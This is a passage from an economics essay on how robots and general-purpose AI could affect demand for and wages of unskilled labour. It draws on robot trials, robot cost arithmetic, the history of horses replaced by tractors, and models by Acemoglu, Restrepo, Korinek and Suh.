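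In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a general-purpose model and suggests that robots could benefit from progress in office AI. But in a simulation, falls cause no damage or injuries, and objects behave as the programmers specified. The result therefore shows that the model can often work out what the robot should do, but not that a physical robot could do it reliably.

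The Mercedes trial and the simulation do not show how well robots would work in unfamiliar homes, where cleaners and care aides do much of their work. Kitchens have different cupboards, and there may be a toy on the stairs. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though it often made mistakes. The same year, the *Wall Street Journal* columnist Joanna Stern tried NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid made by 1X. It took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and an employee wearing a headset controlled it throughout.

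Humanoid robots are also hard to make safe around people. Factories can usually make a robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto a child or a patient. Many factories and warehouses therefore keep humanoids away from people. Care work doesn't allow that separation, because much of an aide's job is touching and lifting someone.

### The people who look after the machines

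Besides driving, taxi drivers clean the car, notice strange noises and deal with drunk passengers. *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) examines how taxi companies reorganise these tasks when they remove the driver. The companies divide some tasks among several workers, combine others into new jobs, and create further jobs to support the software.

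| Machine | Work left for people | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Remote advice, cleaning, charging, repairs, help after accidents, customer support | About 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 Waymo cars |
| Warehouse robots | Repairs, clearing jams, handling awkward items | More than 160 technicians employed for about 1,000 robots at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana |
| Delivery robot | Loading, charging, remote help, rescuing stuck robots | No reliable figure |
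| Humanoid | Supervision, correcting mistakes, repairs, sometimes remote control | No reliable figure |

The two ratios are not comparable, because Waymo's covers only people on duty at any one time, while Amazon's covers everyone on the payroll.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote agents don't drive the cars. In an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked road, the software sends an agent a question, and the agent suggests an answer that the software can reject. Waymo recorded about four stops for remote help per 100 rides in the California filings. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused earlier in 2026 to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene.

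Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes 11,760 hours of work a week, the equivalent of about 290 full-time employees. If human drivers would have needed 200,000 hours for the same rides, remote help replaces about 6 per cent of the lost work. Half of Waymo's remote staff are overseas, so remote jobs in the United States replace only about 3 per cent.

Driverless cars also need people to clean, charge and repair them. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). In Atlanta, Waymo has paid DoorDash couriers to close doors that passengers left open, because the cars can't drive away with a door open.

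Kaplan and colleagues' 2024 model suggests that replacing taxis with driverless ones would remove 57 to 76 per cent of the jobs, counting all these frontline roles. If staff grew in line with rides, rides would have to increase by a factor of 2.3 to 4.2 to keep everyone in work, and probably by more, because large fleets need fewer workers per car. Support work therefore falls well short of replacing the lost driving jobs unless rides become much cheaper and people take many more of them.

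The model also predicts a higher distribution of wages, but that could just reflect the loss of low-paid driving jobs. At Shreveport, Amazon's robot technicians earned at least $24.45 an hour, while most other workers started at $19.50. A warehouse worker would need training to become a technician. Cleaning cars is likely to pay poorly because it requires almost no training.

### What an hour of robot work costs

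An employer considering a robot needs to know what it costs to get as much done as a person does in an hour. A robot that is cheap to run but slow may be more expensive than a worker. The cost is

cost per useful hour = [(price ÷ working life + yearly upkeep) ÷ hours used per year + remote worker's hourly cost ÷ robots per remote worker] ÷ relative speed

Relative speed is the robot's output per hour as a share of a worker's, after allowing for mistakes. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the *Financial Times* in early 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that a humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make. Amazon put the average cost of a warehouse worker's pay and benefits at a little over $30 an hour in 2025.

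| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $150,000 | Top of Goldman Sachs's range |
| Working life | 5 years | Assumption |
| Upkeep | $15,000 a year | Assumption, a tenth of the price |
| Hours used | 4,000 a year | Assumption, two eight-hour shifts on 250 days |
| Remote help | $30 an hour, one person per 43 robots | Amazon's labour cost and Waymo's staffing ratio |
| Relative speed | 40% | Middle of UBTech's range |

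The robot costs $45,000 a year, or $11.25 for each hour of use. Remote help adds 70 cents, for a total of $11.95. Since the robot works at 40 per cent of a person's speed, doing an hour of a person's work costs $11.95 ÷ 0.4, or about $30, almost the same as employing the worker. The cost would be about $40 at the slow end of UBTech's range and $24 at the fast end.

The next table shows what happens if one input improves by a factor of two and the others stay the same.

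| Change | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| Relative speed rises to 80% | $15 |
| Hours used rise to 8,000 a year | $16 |
| Price halves | $20 |
| Working life rises to 10 years | $20 |
| Upkeep halves | $25 |
| One remote worker per 86 robots | $29 |

Speed matters most because all the costs are divided by it. Hours of use matter almost as much, but 8,000 hours a year means running almost day and night, and few employers have that much suitable work. The American company Figure reported that its humanoid at a BMW factory ran for about 1,250 hours over 11 months. At 1,250 hours a year, a useful hour in the example would cost $92.

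Remote help adds little to the cost only because the calculation uses Waymo's favourable ratio of helpers to machines. If one person could watch only two robots, a useful hour would cost $66 with the same machine. A trial in which engineers stand beside a robot therefore gives little idea of its cost in ordinary use. The calculation also leaves out interest, installation and changes to the building, and it uses the cost of making a robot, which is usually lower than the price a customer pays.

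A robot's speed matters much less in a home. Suppose a family pays a cleaner for 150 hours a year and buys a $20,000 robot that lasts five years. The robot costs $4,000 a year, or about $27 for each hour of the cleaner's work it replaces, before repairs. It costs the same whether it finishes the kitchen in one hour or three, because the family has no other use for it. But if a remote worker has to guide it the whole time, a robot that takes three times as long as the cleaner needs three hours of paid help to replace one hour of cleaning.

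## What would have to change for demand for unskilled labour to fall

A robot that could do everything a cleaner does, at lower cost, would remove the main reason cleaning jobs have survived. But demand for unskilled labour could also fall without such a machine. Past automation left plenty of low-skill work because several conditions held, often at the same time.

| Condition | Example | What would end it |
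|---|---|---|
| People still do some of the necessary tasks | Cashiers after barcode scanners | Machines that can do the rest of the job |
| Buyers want much more as prices fall | Cotton cloth in the nineteenth century | Saturated demand, or savings too small to cut prices |
| New tasks go to people with little training | Packing and delivering online orders | New tasks that need long training or go straight to machines |
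| Displaced workers can do the work that remains | Young women after dial telephones | Jobs that are too far away, too skilled or too few |

These conditions depend on one another. Under Bessen's elasticity rule, higher sales add jobs only if people still do some of the work, and new tasks help only the displaced workers who can do them.

### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought that machines might replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used the comparison to criticise productivity figures. If a farm brings in the same harvest with fewer horses each year, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the farmer sells the last one. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production in the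 same way.

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, describes how the Liverpool and Manchester railway cut daily coaches between the two cities from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses had to haul them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Handloom weavers had gained from machine spinning for the same reason.

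Motor vehicles then took over the short journeys, and tractors took over ploughing. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Demand for transport was growing faster than ever, but this no longer raised demand for horses because engines could do nearly all of the transport.

The best-known figures for the rise and fall of American horses leave mules out of the total for 1900. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, give 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, and 3 million in 1960, a fall of nearly 88 per cent. But the U.S. Department of Agriculture gives about 4.3 million for 1840, and six times that is 26 million. A fall of 88 per cent to 3 million also implies a peak of about 25 million. The figure of 21 million matches the 1900 census count of horses alone, which Roberts reprints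 in *Appendix IV Number And Value Of Horses*. The growth and the collapse were still about as large as Brynjolfsson and McAfee say.

The change from horses to tractors took decades. Olmstead and Rhode found in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* that early tractors could do only some of the work, so many farms used both tractors and horses for years. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor but no horses or mules. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor manufacturer had assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. So if machines and workers share a job for a long time, that is weak evidence that they always will.

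### How people differ from horses

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, pointed out in 1965 that the supply of horses fell soon after the demand for them did (Digitopoly, *An old result on automation and wages*, 2019). Owners bred fewer horses, but the number of people looking for work does not adjust in the same way, so a fall in demand for labour is more likely to lower wages.

Other differences favour people. They can learn new tasks, which raises demand for their labour and so their wages. They are also customers, and some of what they want to buy is another person's company or attention. Their other spending does less to support demand for their labour, because people can only spend what they earn or own, and machines could make most of what they buy.

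People can also own the machines. This mainly affects their income, although someone with income besides wages can more easily refuse a badly paid job. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the example of Alaska, which pays every eligible resident a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2014 it paid $1,884, roughly what a full-time American cashier earned in three weeks in 2025. But the richest 1 per cent held about 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014, so most unskilled workers would gain little from higher profits unless ownership became broader. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which automation lowers household consumption under one set of assumptions, including concentrated ownership, and raises it under another, including broader ownership. Bayraktar assumes that machines displace low-skill work,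 so his results concern who gains from automation, not whether it reduces demand for that work.

Finally, people can vote or revolt. Voters can support incomes by taxing the owners of machines, or support demand for labour by requiring employers to use human workers.

### The race between automation and new tasks

In *The race between machines and humans*, Acemoglu and Restrepo reply to Leontief that people, unlike horses, have an advantage over machines in new and more complex tasks. As long as such tasks appear quickly enough, people can keep losing old tasks to machines without running out of work.

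In the simple version of their model, where labour's share of income is the share of tasks people do, total demand for labour falls approximately when

(tasks automated − new tasks for people) ÷ tasks people do > growth of value added

The same condition can be worked out for unskilled workers alone. In the invented economy below, machines take over equal amounts of skilled and unskilled work each year, but most new tasks go to skilled workers.

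| Percentage points of all tasks | Skilled workers | Unskilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks they do at the start | 40 | 20 |
| Lost to machines in a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New tasks gained in a year | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Growth of value added needed to keep demand steady | 0.25% | 2% |

If the economy grows by 1 per cent, demand for skilled workers rises and demand for unskilled workers falls. Complex tasks also usually take time to learn, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer to Leontief is less reassuring for workers with little training than for workers in general.

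Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe how automation can slow itself down. When machines displace people, wages fall relative to the cost of machines, so inventors have less reason to automate further and more reason to create new work for people. But this happens only while machines are fairly expensive, and if they become cheap enough, it is profitable to automate everything.

Another objection is that new tasks might not need people. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine very small tasks that people could already do. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, typing a request, reading the answer and judging it. A machine that can do each of these things could do the new job as soon as the job appears. In the past, machines built for one purpose could rarely do that, so new work nearly always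 went to people.

### Average wages and unskilled wages

Several economists have asked whether automation could lower wages in general. Simon's answer starts from the fact that, under competition, the price of a product just covers the cost of labour and capital:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

Suppose a product sells for 1, and each unit takes 0.5 of labour and 0.4 of capital. The price just covers wages and the capital used, plus interest on that capital. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the wage is then 1.16. A new machine cuts the labour needed to 0.4 and raises the capital needed to 0.45. Competition passes the gain on to workers, and the wage rises to about 1.32, although each unit takes less work. The wage would fall below its old level only if firms' demand for machines pushed the interest rate above about 19 per cent.

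In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove a more general version with many products and many kinds of worker. They assume that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive and that the interest rate stays the same. Under these assumptions, new technology raises the average wage as long as investment goods, such as machinery, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that they have become relatively cheaper.

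The theorem applies to the average wage and guarantees a gain for at least one type of worker, but other types can still lose badly. Suppose a third of workers are unskilled and earn $15 an hour, while the rest earn $30. If unskilled pay falls to $10 and skilled pay rises to $36, the average still rises from $25 to more than $27. Caselli and Manning accept that some workers might find no employer even at a wage of zero. Everyone gains if people can freely choose their occupation, but a 50-year-old warehouse worker can't easily become a nurse.

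The result also depends on labour being the main thing in short supply. If robots needed a rare mineral, its owners could take the gains instead. Interest rates are another weak point. The economist Ben Moll replied to Digitopoly that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to them. Caselli and Manning compare economies only after they have fully adjusted, so workers could lose for years before then. If robots became identical to people, labour would no longer be scarce. Wages and all prices in their model would then fall to zero, which they take as a sign that the model can't describe such a world.

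### When machines can do nearly every task

Korinek and Suh study the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. In their model, tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back output, and people and machines are equally good at any task both can do.

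Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of equipment per worker and A a measure of productivity. With Korinek and Suh's usual elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output per worker Y and the wage w are

Y = A ÷ [Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)²]

w = Y² × (1 − Φ)² ÷ A

These formulas apply when K is greater than Φ ÷ (1 − Φ). Otherwise some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and the wage is A. The table uses A = 1.

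| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, K = 9 | Wage, K = 9 | Wage, K = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With nine units of equipment per worker, automation at first raises wages because people can concentrate on the tasks that limit output. As fewer tasks remain, more people crowd into them, and each additional worker adds less to output. Wages then fall, even though output is still rising and machines can't yet do everything. Wages could therefore still fall after rising for two centuries.

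More equipment delays the fall in demand for unskilled labour. When the share of tasks done by machines rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the wage drops from 4.3 to 3.2 if the amount of equipment stays the same, but rises to 7.0 if it doubles. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages |
|---|---|---|
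| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising; output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but hard ones remain | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

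The model's starting values imply that a collapse leaves the wage at a little over a third of its initial level. Output grows by about 18 per cent a year in the long run, which requires building factories and power plants at a rate no economy has ever sustained. Wages do worse if land or minerals limit growth. When such resources receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even with automation at the business-as-usual pace. But wages can rise again after a collapse if AI speeds up research enough to raise productivity everywhere.

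Acemoglu (2025) argues in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages* that more capital reliably raises wages only if it doesn't change which technologies people develop and use. If cheap computing power leads companies to invent more ways of replacing workers, investment could speed up automation, the side of Korinek and Suh's race that pushes wages down.

In one extension of the model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do, with difficulty defined as difficulty for a machine, and automation harms the least skilled first. As Moravec observed, tasks that are hard for machines are often easy for people, so the extension does not show that today's unskilled workers would be harmed first.

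### What people would earn if every task were automatable

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the endpoint of automation. He assumes that computers can do any kind of work if they have enough computing power, including physical work through the machines they control, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't have to.

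Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, often alongside people. A person who does it earns the value of the computing power saved:

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Suppose the computing power, energy and machinery needed to replace a warehouse worker cost $9 an hour. No employer would then pay the worker more than $9 an hour, and competition between employers would keep the pay from falling much below that. Some supplementary work stays entirely with people, but it pays less than the cost of replacing them, because employers would use machines if it paid more.

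Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers around 2023. By these estimates, eight billion brains had between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. This suggests that the limit is a long way off, but the ratios are a poor guide to timing because computers need far fewer operations than brains for many tasks.

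Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, assuming that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If employers outside paid them less than that in total, the economy could produce more by letting them move. But if land and energy are also scarce, data centres could bid up their prices, and the people in the zone might not be able to afford what they had before.

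Unskilled workers have two further reasons not to rely on this guarantee. First, it covers the total wages of all workers, and cleaners could not recreate the old economy without its engineers and doctors. Second, the comparison is with an economy that has no computing power. In the table based on Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is the same when machines do everything as when they do nothing, but much higher in between. Average wages could therefore fall far below present levels without contradicting Restrepo's optimistic result about them.

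How suddenly pay would fall depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the necessary software doesn't exist yet, a breakthrough can lower pay in an occupation at once. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have jobs in 2030 that are not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

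### Comparative advantage

Some economists consider permanent mass unemployment nearly impossible because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything should specialise in what they are least bad at. Joel Mokyr and two colleagues made this argument about robots in 2015. The argument correctly shows that people would still have something useful to do, but not what they would be paid.

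Suppose a robot can clean five hotel rooms or pack 50 parcels in an hour, while a person can clean two rooms or pack five parcels. The robot gives up ten parcels for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only two and a half. The person should therefore clean rooms, even though the robot is faster at both jobs.

But a hotel will not pay the person more than it would pay a robot to clean the same rooms:

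highest possible wage = hourly cost of a robot × (rooms per hour by a person ÷ rooms per hour by a robot)

| Hourly cost of a robot | Cost per room | Most a hotel would pay a person per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $10 | $20 |
| $20 | $4 | $8 |
| $10 | $2 | $4 |

If food, rent and travel to work cost the equivalent of $12 an hour, the person can live on the wage only in the first row. If the minimum wage were $12, the hotel would not employ anyone in the other two rows. Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee work at some wage without guaranteeing a living wage.

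How much unskilled workers can earn depends crucially on whether robots are scarce. Suppose building and running a robot costs $20 an hour, but there are so few that each can earn $50 an hour packing parcels. A hotel then has to pay $50 an hour to attract a robot. If the robot cleans 2.5 times as fast as a person, a human cleaner can earn up to $20 an hour. Comparative advantage protects people best when robots are this scarce. As manufacturers build more robots, the price of packing falls until a robot earns only $20 an hour, and the cleaner's maximum falls to $8. In the earlier example of a humanoid in a warehouse, replacing an hour of a person's work cost about $30, so robots do not yet limit pay to a very low level.

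Cheap robots would also lower the price of some things workers buy. If a cleaner spends half of her $8 on goods and half on rent, and the price of goods halves, she needs $6 to live as before. If her pay has fallen to $4, she is still a third short. Rent is a particular problem because robots can't make more land where people want to live.

Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed stables, veterinary care and a farmer's time. Once a horse's work was worth less than its upkeep, keeping it lost money, even if it was relatively better at ploughing than at hauling.

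### Human service and legal requirements

The ceiling on pay does not apply if customers will not accept a machine in place of a person at any price. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think this is the strongest reason human labour will not soon disappear. People go to a bar partly for the welcome, and a coach can motivate them in a way that an exercise video can't. Horses have kept this kind of work in racing, because spectators pay to see horses run.

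Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive very capable machines. He asks whether parents would reject an AI system for lacking a human touch if it could diagnose their sick child better than any doctor. His argument is persuasive when customers mainly want a result, but less so when the other person is part of what they are buying. Much unskilled work is valued mainly for its result, such as packing parcels for customers who never meet the packer. Waiting tables, looking after children and keeping an elderly person company are more likely to remain human jobs, although even there some customers would choose a much cheaper machine.

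The amount people spend on personal service would matter as much as their preference for human providers. Workers now receive roughly 60 per cent of income in rich countries. If machines did everything except personal service, and people spent 10 per cent of their income on that, total income would have to grow sixfold to keep total pay the same. That is possible in an economy with very productive machines. But everyone who had lost other work would compete for these jobs, and the best-paid ones would probably go to people with unusual talent or charm.

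Laws can also reserve work for people. In 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks, and it still had attendants long after most of the country had switched to self-service. Oregon had a similar ban but dropped most of it in 2023. Such rules preserve unskilled jobs at the expense of customers, but only while voters are willing to keep them.

Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. These jobs are skilled, but enough of them could still help unskilled workers by reducing competition for other work. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government starts to intervene in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually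 gives up almost everything it could have produced. A government could in principle allow the automation and pay people from the proceeds, though that would support their income and not the demand for their labour.

### Signs that the pattern is breaking

The number of jobs lost to machines is a poor warning sign of falling demand for unskilled labour, because automation has always removed jobs. Output per worker is also a poor sign, as Leontief's example of horses shows. Changes in the conditions that have protected unskilled work are more useful signs.

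| Condition | Sign that it is failing | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People still do some of the necessary tasks | Paid human hours per room cleaned or order delivered fall towards zero, counting remote helpers and repair staff | Customers or overseas workers have taken over the tasks |
| Buyers want much more as prices fall | Prices fall and sales rise, but total paid hours in the industry still fall | A recession, or customers moving to a rival product |
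| New tasks go to people with little training | Few new kinds of job are open to beginners, and new warehouses and restaurants open with hardly any staff | Employers ask for qualifications they don't need |
| Displaced workers can do the work that remains | Fewer displaced workers without degrees find a job within a year, or their pay drops further when they do | High unemployment throughout the economy |

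For the first row, the strongest sign would be general-purpose robots cleaning unfamiliar buildings for months, with little human help and at a lower cost than local cleaners. If cleaners' pay then began to fall with the cost of hiring a robot, that would be good evidence that machines were limiting their wages.

Good evidence that demand for unskilled labour had fallen across the economy would be a drop in both employment and real pay in many unskilled occupations, lasting several years, while unemployment among other workers stayed low. Evidence from one occupation wouldn't be enough. A widespread drop would be particularly convincing in the United States now, because the number of workers without degrees is shrinking, which should be pushing their pay up.
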